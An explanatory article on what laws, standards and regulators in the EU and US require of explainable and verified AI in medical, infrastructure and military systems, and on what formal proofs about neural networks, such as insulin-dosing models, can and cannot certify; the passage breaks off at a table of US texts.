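# Legal Requirements for Explainable and Verified AI in Military, Medical and Infrastructure Systems, and What Formal Verification Can Certify

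## What explainability, verification and formal proof mean

Laws, military directives and technical standards now require, in various wordings, that artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, medical devices and infrastructure be understandable to people and checked before use. One way to check a system is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that the system meets a written specification. Engineers have long applied it to railway signalling and computer chips, and over roughly the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI.

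Whether a formal proof can satisfy the legal rules is an open question. The rules cover people, purposes and real conditions. For example, a clinician has to understand a medical device, and the device has to suit the patients who use it. A proof shows that a model meets a specification, so somebody must show by other means that the model and the specification match the real world.

### An insulin dose, and who asks about it

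People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to dose it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, and too much can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas does much of the dosing work for them. A sensor reads glucose every few minutes, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin, which it cannot take back. In some experimental systems the algorithm is a neural network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits into 11 Kb of storage.

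Suppose such a network recommends two units of insulin. The patient wants to know why the dose is two units and whether to take it before going for a run. Her doctor, reviewing a month of doses, mainly wants to know which inputs generally affect the network's recommendations and which patients it serves badly. An engineer at the manufacturer wants to trace a bad dose to its cause. The regulator, who won't see this dose, needs evidence that the manufacturer specified what the device must do, that the device does it, and that doing it helps people with diabetes.

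Some of these are requests for explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The process includes the system's design, data and documentation. For certification, it helps to define an explanation as information that lets a specified person (an operator, a clinician, a patient or an assessor) understand why a system gave an output or how it works. If the requirement does not specify the person, nobody can test whether a system meets it, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a patient.

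The question "Why two units?" calls for a local explanation, which accounts for a single output. For example, glucose may have climbed quickly in the past half hour while little earlier insulin is still active. The doctor needs a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves across its whole range of inputs. Even many local explanations do not amount to a global one, because they cover only situations that have already come up. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly as their own explanations. Neural networks are not, so their explanations usually come from separate software that approximates or probes them after the fact.

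The patient and the assessor also need different explanations. The patient has a minute and needs one reason in plain words, so the regulator's file would not help with a decision about a dose. The assessor, who judges the evidence for a regulator or a certification body, may have weeks and needs the origin of the training data, the design decisions, the test records and the known failures, almost none of which a message on the pump's screen can provide.

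Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A network might recommend insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low because it has wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose. An explanation that gives this reason is accurate, but the dose is still dangerous. The opposite failure is harder to spot, because the software gives a physiologically sensible reason even though the network arrived at the dose some other way.

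### Verification and validation

ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The wording quoted here is from Electropedia's *verification* (2015), a vocabulary entry now marked obsolete, which takes the definition from ISO 9000. Testing, expert review and proof can all provide objective evidence.

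Validation is evidence that the system, as specified, serves its intended use in the real world. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, gives the example of a defibrillator that could meet its requirements when professionals use it in an operating room but fail them when a layperson uses it on a wet street at night.

A system can pass verification but fail validation. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations, and proved that its doses never push the concentration over a set limit. A network that always recommended almost no vancomycin would also pass verification, but it would leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that a trained network could meet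 the specification.

A system can also fail verification and still work well in use. The 11 Kb insulin network imitates an earlier algorithm, and Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's. Six adults used the network for a week of ordinary life. Their average glucose fell, and they spent only 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. If the specification had required every dose to be within 0.0317 units of the original's, the network would have failed verification because of the remaining 1%, even though its users did well.

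A one-week study of six people is weak evidence of validity, and the evidence from the rest of the field is not much stronger. Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin systems published between 2020 and 2025. None showed an increase in severe low-glucose episodes or other serious harm, but most were small and short.

### What a proof consists of

Formal verification proves that a model of a system satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and each provable statement in it is called a property.

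For a neural network the model is easy to come by, because the network already is a mathematical function. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, studied networks that predict glucose an hour ahead, the kind of forecast on which an artificial pancreas could base a dose. Fourteen numbers go in: seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past half hour. They pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. In these networks the units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With x for the list of inputs, W for a layer's table of weights and b for its constants, a network with two such layers computes

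h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

forecast = w₃·h₂ + b₃

A network with eight units in each layer, like the simplest one that Kushner and colleagues tried, has about 200 weights and constants. Training adjusts them until the forecasts fit past data. The whole function can be inspected, but no line of it can be read as a reason. Logical Hacking, a research site on software assurance, notes that this complicates certification, because the proof techniques in industrial standards usually compare an implementation, such as source code, with a specification, and a trained network has no human-readable implementation to compare.

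The property that Kushner and colleagues chose comes from physiology. All else equal, more insulin must not raise predicted glucose. If F is the network's function and I one of its insulin inputs, then for every added amount ε between 0 and 0.1 units,

F(…, I + ε, …) ≤ F(…, I, …)

The stated set contains every history in which glucose stays between 40 and 400 mg/dL and changes by no more than 25 between readings, with at most one large insulin dose, of up to 5 units.

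Two networks trained in the ordinary way violated the property, even though their root-mean-square errors of 46 and 47 mg/dL were better than the 56 of a baseline that assumes glucose stays constant. In one violation, built on glucose readings from a real patient, glucose had dropped to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Raising a single past insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units increased the forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this network might respond to low glucose by giving more insulin. The likely cause is that people take large doses before meals, meals raise glucose, and the networks received records of insulin but not of meals. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) reports a similar error in a model that had learned that carbohydrates lower glucose.

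Kushner and colleagues then built a third network, constraining the signs of its weights so that insulin could never raise the forecast, and verified that it has this property. It was nearly as accurate as the other two, with 61% of its forecasts falling within 20% of the true value, compared with 63% and 62%. The proof rules out one dangerous kind of mistake across the whole stated set. However, it does not address the 39% of forecasts that were further off, and a network that ignored insulin altogether would also satisfy the property.

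Testing, by contrast, compares a system's outputs with the correct ones for only a sample of inputs. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, tested glucose forecasters by adding a correction dose of insulin to records in which glucose was high, then checking that the forecast fell or stayed the same. Three common types of network passed in a median of 41%, 11% and 1% of the test cases, although their half-hour forecasts had median errors of only about 16 to 19 mg/dL. A network trained to agree with a simple physiological model reached 85%. The problem that Kushner and colleagues found in 2020 therefore still occurs in networks trained in the ordinary way. The test also estimates how often the problem occurs in realistic data, which Kushner and colleagues' proof method does not do. But it cannot show that the problem never occurs, because even a score of 100% would cover only the cases tested.

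A proof covers every input in its stated set and nothing outside it, so the choice of set matters as much as the choice of property. If the set is too wide, the analysis finds failures that no patient will ever experience. The first violation that Kushner and colleagues present involved a pattern of glucose readings seldom seen in patients, and a manufacturer could fairly have dismissed it. They therefore repeated the analysis on 10,800 glucose histories from a clinical trial and found violations of nearly the same size. A set that is too narrow leaves patients out. The vancomycin proof covers people who weigh between 50 and 100 kg, so it does not apply to someone who weighs 105 kg.

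That proof also needed a model of the body. A check on the network establishes that each new dose, added to the drug already in the blood, peaks below the limit, and a further proof extends this to any number of doses. Daggitt (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divides a dosing problem in the same way, starting with the safety of the whole system and then turning to the network's part in it. Sirman and colleagues model the body as a single well-mixed container, with absorption and elimination constants that must be supplied for each patient. Their formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses that the network gives, so any drug in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is left out of the total. The theorem holds for that formula, but a clinician told that the concentration "never exceeds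 the limit" would naturally take it to include all the drug in the patient's blood.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that carries out such proofs. It is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Suppose the specification forbids any dose above 5 units, and the largest dose the network can ever recommend is 4.8. A verifier that computes only a rough upper bound may get 5.3 and report that it cannot decide. This verifier is sound but incomplete, and its failure to decide is not evidence that the network exceeds the limit. A complete verifier would eventually confirm the property, but for a large network this may take too long to be practical.

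Soundness matters more than completeness for certification. An incomplete verifier wastes effort and may hold back a good product, but an unsound one can certify a network that recommends 6 units. Soundness usually describes the method on paper, and the program that implements the method can have bugs. Sirman and colleagues concede that a bug in their solver could invalidate their result, because the proof assistant that checks the rest of the argument accepts the solver's answer as an assumption without rechecking it.

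### How strongly a rule binds

Whether a manufacturer must do any of this depends on the kind of text that requires it. A legislature passes a statute, which binds everyone within its scope. An agency issues regulations under powers that a statute gives it, and these are also binding but cannot override the statute. An internal directive is an order from a ministry or agency to its own staff. It can stop an official from approving a weapon, but it places no direct legal duty on the manufacturer. Guidance sets out how a regulator thinks people can comply, and a company may take another route if it can persuade the regulator that the route is as good. The European Union uses "regulation" and "directive" differently. An EU regulation is legislation that applies directly in every member state, and an EU directive is legislation that member states must turn into national law.

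Expert bodies write technical standards, which are voluntary until something else makes them compulsory. A contract can make a standard compulsory for a single supplier. A buyer could also require a formal proof by contract, even where no law mentions one.

A regulation can make a standard's definitions binding on a whole industry. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the US rule for medical device manufacturers, requires them to follow ISO 13485, the industry's quality management standard, and adopts the definitions in ISO 9000 with some exceptions. Where ISO 13485 conflicts with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Act prevails. If a manufacturer does not comply, its device is legally "adulterated" and the manufacturer faces regulatory action. The rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a page from the Food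 and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it. The ISO 9000 definitions of verification and validation are therefore now legally binding on, for example, an American maker of insulin pumps.

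## European Union rules on high-risk AI and the right to an explanation

A company that sells an AI-driven insulin pump in the European Union must comply with medical device law and will soon have to comply with the AI Act too. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Most of its technical duties concern systems classed as high-risk. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the system. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program is a deployer, but a patient who wears a pump at home is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

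### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the regulation's original text, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use (AGORA's unofficial copy, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024).

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. If one of those laws requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system that is the product or a safety component of it is high-risk. The list includes the EU Medical Device Regulation, which requires an outside assessment for automated insulin dosing, so the pump's network is high-risk.

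The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but they apply to products in Section B, such as aircraft and trains, mostly through each sector's own rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved industrial machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

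The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties) give the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A provider can avoid classification under Annex III if its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but it has to document that judgement.

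Both routes rely on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for the non-safety side of performance optimisation do not qualify. However, a network that forecasts electricity demand may be high-risk if a bad forecast could black out a hospital, even if the grid operator bought it purely to save money. Classifying the network therefore requires working out what happens when the forecast is wrong, as well as knowing its intended purpose.

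Article 6(5) also required the Commission to publish guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. It issued a draft in 2026. Guidelines do not bind the courts. Anyone relying on the draft should also check that its examples fit the definition of a safety component as amended in July.

The AI Act's rules do not apply to weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the user is. The exclusion depends on how a system is used rather than on its technology, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that it is not absolute. If the border police also use an army's image-recognition system, the Act can apply to it.

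The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, with these results for the systems at issue:

| System | Route | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety component in a water, gas or power network | Annex III, point 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Annex III, point 5 | 2 December 2027 |
| Network that doses insulin | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
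| Safety component in industrial machinery | Annex I, Section B | Through machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| System used only by armed forces | Excluded | Never |

Even after the relevant date, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model beforehand can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A pump launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years, subject only to medical device law. Retraining its network could end the exemption if the change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

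The Commission may also reduce the duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where sector law already gives equal or better protection, and in those areas it may limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. A pump manufacturer preparing for 2028 does not yet know which of these requirements will apply in full.

### What a provider must show

*Article 9* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds but must do so before seeing the results.

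A probabilistic threshold is a different kind of statement from the properties in a formal proof. Suppose the manufacturer decides that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommended doses may exceed 5 units. If it tests n cases drawn at random from real use and none fails, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With p = 0.0001, that takes about 30,000 tests without a single failure. A proof that no dose exceeds 5 units for any input in a stated set works differently. Provided the device behaves as the model does, a failure can then occur only when an input falls outside the set, so

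probability of failure ≤ probability that an input falls outside the set

The proof could replace many tests of the dose limit. The manufacturer would still have to measure how often real patients produce inputs outside the set, and Article 9 would still require testing.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance to authorities and outside assessors. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the testing and validation procedures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (Better Regulation, 2024, pre-publication copy). For a medical device, the provider prepares one file that covers both the AI Act and the device rules (Article 11, Future of Life Institute copy). A formal proof could go into that file as evidence, but nothing in Articles 9 to 15 or Annex IV requires one, and testing is the only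 verification method they prescribe.

Logs provide further evidence once a system is running. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can spot new risks, monitor the system after sale and follow its operation. The article sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so the provider of an insulin pump must decide what to log. To reconstruct a bad dose, an engineer would need at least the glucose readings, the earlier doses and the version of the network, because the dose alone would not show whether the sensor or the network went wrong.

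*Article 13* comes closest to a general duty of explainability. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a system without such features complies. Under *Recital 72*, the broader recital behind the article, deployers should be able to understand how the system works. A court might use that to read Article 13 more strictly.

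The duty is owed to deployers, so in the insulin example it protects the clinic but not the patient at home, who has to rely on the instructions that medical device law requires.

*Article 14* concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. "As appropriate and proportionate", they must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the habit of trusting it automatically, override it, and stop it so that it halts "in a safe state". A stop button that simply shut off the pump's insulin would endanger a person with type 1 diabetes, who cannot go without insulin for long. Falling back to a fixed background rate might be safer. Formal verification is well suited to the precise question of whether the software always reaches that state after someone presses the button, but whether the rate is right for the patient is a medical question.

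*Recital 73*, on oversight, goes a little further in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, stating that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override. One example would be a dose cap in code separate from the neural network. Ordinary software of that kind is far easier to verify formally than a neural network.

*Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no figure. The provider declares the accuracy and the metrics, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Whether a system counts as accurate can depend on the metric chosen. For the insulin network that imitates an older algorithm, a provider could declare how closely the doses match the original's, or how much of the day patients spend in a healthy glucose range, which is much closer to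 what patients care about.

In Article 15, robustness means being "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup systems are an accepted way to achieve it. A proof of "local robustness" usually shows only that an output does not change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. Such a proof is most relevant to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which Article 15 covers under cybersecurity. It would do little to show that an insulin pump copes with a failing glucose sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high, unless the stated distance were that large. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and observe that they had received little attention.

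### Who checks, and against which standards

In a conformity assessment, a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, the provider does this alone. A water company that buys a high-risk safety component may therefore be relying on the supplier's own judgement, and may want the contract to require further evidence.

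When a medical device needs an outside assessor, a notified body (an organisation designated by a member state) checks that it meets the AI requirements along with the others. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. However, under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only when necessary and after other reasonable means have failed. Formal verification usually needs the network's weights, so an assessor who wants to check a proof independently would have to arrange access with the provider or show that other means were not enough.

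Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. These are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are late in writing them for the AI Act, and the European Parliament and Council gave this delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18286 on quality management, and the two-part prEN 18229, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight in its first part and accuracy and robustness in its second.

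The delay makes it harder for some manufacturers to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

Any European rule on formal methods would most naturally belong in the accuracy and robustness part of prEN 18229. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) already covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A provider may follow it, but an international standard gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Unless a cited European standard accepts proofs as evidence, a provider that relies on a proof must persuade the assessor that the proven property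 is relevant to Article 15.

Researchers have tried to supply the missing detail. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sorted the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divided those into 48 smaller ones and attached 66 verification activities. Of these activities, 53 are controls, which check an organisation's processes and safeguards, and 13 are tests, which measure behaviour empirically.

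None of the 66 activities is assigned to formal methods. Those listed under robustness are stress tests, simulated attacks, deliberate fault injection, checks for data drift and fallback arrangements. Those for explainability are common techniques that estimate which inputs influenced an output. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is cited for risk analysis, risk control and performance evidence, but no activity consists of proving a property. The two categories, organisational processes and empirical measurements, also have no obvious place for a proof.

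Buscemi and colleagues tried the framework on a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The system combines machine learning with explicit logical rules, so at least part of it should be a good candidate for proof, but the robustness evidence they describe comes from simulated heavy traffic and synthetic attacks. A proof would still be admissible. The framework does not claim to be exhaustive, and it deliberately leaves out sector standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which covers formal methods. But an assessor who used the framework as a checklist would never ask for a proof and might not know where to record one.

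### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision affecting them on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an account of how the model computed its output.

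The Article 86 right to an explanation covers few military, medical or infrastructure systems. It applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that this exception removes digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Purely military systems are outside the Act. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, so a patient has no Article 86 right to an explanation of an insulin dose or a scan result unless the system also has a use listed in Annex III.

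Some health decisions remain covered under point 5 of Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, and systems that rank emergency calls or triage emergency patients. Someone whose ambulance call was put at the back of the queue could ask what part the software played. She usually could not ask the same about the hospital's diagnostic network, though it might matter just as much to her survival.

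The right's starting date is also unclear. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply.

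Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this makes it secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing of personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

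Those provisions do not depend on the AI Act's risk classes, so they can reach some cases that Article 86 misses. If an energy company's software automatically cut off a household because of its payment record, the household could probably ask why, but a resident could not ask about a safety system that shut a gas main for the whole street. The main limit is the word "solely". If a doctor weighs a network's recommendation before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22. Article 22 may still apply if the doctor follows the recommendation every time, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in the *Schufa* case on credit scoring, that a score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An automatic insulin dose involves no doctor, but it is unsettled whether the dose counts as a "decision" under the GDPR.

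In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court clarified what explanation a person can expect to receive. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the assessment had worked. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to understand the result and challenge it.

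The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. In the insulin example, such an explanation might be "if your glucose had been steady instead of rising, the dose would have been one unit". This is easy to understand, and software can check it by rerunning the network with the changed input. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy, because after-the-fact explanation software can give a sensible reason that played no part in the network's output.

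Companies often resist such requests by citing trade secrets. Chambers summarises the ruling as allowing access to trade-secret information where necessary. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, applies a similar test to Article 86, under which explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A formal proof would usually fail for the same reason as the algorithm. A patient who asks why she received two units learns very little from several hundred pages of machine-checked proof that no patient ever receives more than five.

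## Rules for medical AI in the United States and Europe

In 2016 the US Congress decided that some software for advising clinicians is not legally a medical device, provided it explains its advice well enough for them to check the reasoning. Developers can sell such software without the FDA's permission. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### Software that a clinician can check

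The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, goes through four criteria. To qualify, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional; and
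4. have the purpose of letting that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

An AI-driven insulin pump fails the first criterion because the FDA counts repeated readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. A single laboratory glucose result would count as medical information instead. A network that analyzes scans also fails, however explainable it is. Explainability is therefore decisive only for software that works from records, test results and written findings and advises a professional who has time to think.

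For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Developers do not have to publish the model's weights. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is still a device because it does not give the clinician enough information to tell which inputs it considers, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

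That program could avoid FDA review with the same model if its developer disclosed more. A program with weak evidence could also avoid review if its developer described the evidence openly, and no FDA reviewer would have examined the studies first. Under the statute, the need for review also depends on the software's intended purpose, not on how clinicians use it. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, but it says only that some developers "may need" to test whether users can review the advice.

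The FDA relaxed its reading of the test on 6 January 2026, without first seeking public comment, and issued a small correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new text with the 2022 version, under which software that offered a single answer was a device. The FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency could withdraw this concession without a change in the law.

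The same concession covers some risk scores, which the FDA previously regulated. A program may predict a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it needs FDA review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for a recommendation. An estimate of the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can qualify for the concession. The cutoff lies somewhere between 24 hours and 90 days, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has defined neither "time-critical" nor "clinically appropriate".

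Developers may also disclose less than before. The FDA now accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload. A summary could help a busy clinician, but it can also be too general to review. Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with proprietary algorithms but worry that risk scores that have not been properly validated could endanger patients.

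### What the FDA asks of a regulated device

Software that fails the test is a device, and the evidence it needs depends on its risk class, from I (low) to III (high). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices have been in class II and have reached the market through a 510(k) notification. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The older device does not have to use AI, as long as the AI in the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

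The quality system rule that took effect in February 2026 also applies. eCFR's *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system* requires manufacturers of class II and III devices, and of class I devices automated with software, to follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485. An FDA training presentation illustrates the clause with a device that first responders carry. The designers turn the need for something "portable" into a measurable requirement, a weight of three pounds, plus or minus one. They verify the design by weighing the device on a calibrated scale. They validate it by putting production units into the emergency bags of Coast Guard crews to see whether the crews can carry and use them.

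The clause also requires design inputs to be complete, unambiguous and free of conflicts. The presentation gives "three pounds plus or minus one kilogram" as an example of a bad input. Formal specification could help even before anyone attempts a proof, because the writer has to settle units and ranges, and a solver can often find requirements that contradict one another. Completeness is harder to check, because a tool can't infer from the listed requirements that crews also need the device to survive salt water.

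The FDA may see none of these records before the device goes on sale, because it generally checks compliance with the quality rule through inspections rather than during 510(k) review. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. Since February, inspectors can also read internal and supplier audits, which the old rule did not let them see, according to the FDA's answers to manufacturers' questions.

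Manufacturers commonly follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the software life cycle. It grades software by the harm a failure could cause: class A if no injury is possible, B if an injury would not be serious, and C if the failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Software that doses insulin would normally be in class C, where the manufacturer must document a detailed design for each software unit and verify the unit against it. This works well for a dose cap written in ordinary code but badly for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on trained weights rather than readable code. Manufacturers may choose the verification method, so a proof would be acceptable. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

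The FDA's most detailed advice on AI is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends describing each model well enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". It also warns manufacturers that AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, which is not what the FDA means by it.

Much of the recommended evidence is statistical. Manufacturers should fix the study plan before seeing the results, test on independent data, and report performance separately by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. A good average can hide poor results in one group, especially if a model has learned to treat a demographic trait as a sign of disease. The FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For a tool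 that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool. A proof about the model could go into the submission's section on software verification, but it could not replace a reader study, because it would not show how well doctors perform with the tool.

The FDA's draft defines transparency as giving people information they can understand and act on, and it counts patients as users if they operate a device or make decisions based on its output. Model cards, which briefly summarize a model's purpose, performance and limits, are optional. The draft warns that badly designed explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" and recommends testing them on the people who will use them. Disclosing a serious risk may also not be enough to control it. For example, if a pump gives children the wrong dose, disclosing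 this on the label would not make it safe for them.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. Its device centre has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which has lower priority than the A-list.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

The FDA judges a device at one point in time, but manufacturers often want to retrain an AI model as new data arrive. Changes that could affect safety or effectiveness generally require another submission. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

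The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. An insulin pump manufacturer might propose to retrain its network each year on new glucose records, keeping the same inputs and intended patients. The protocol could require that, on a fixed test set, the new version predicts no more time below 70 mg/dL than the old one, and that it still never recommends more than 5 units. The manufacturer could prove that the second requirement holds, repeating the proof for each new set of weights. If the new version failed either check, the old one would stay in use.

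A plan cannot cover every future improvement. Extending the pump from adults to children would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would normally need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when a change requires a new submission. The AI Act also allows for planned changes, which do not count as substantial modifications if the provider documented them at the first conformity assessment.

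Only some of the US texts are binding:

| Text | Status |
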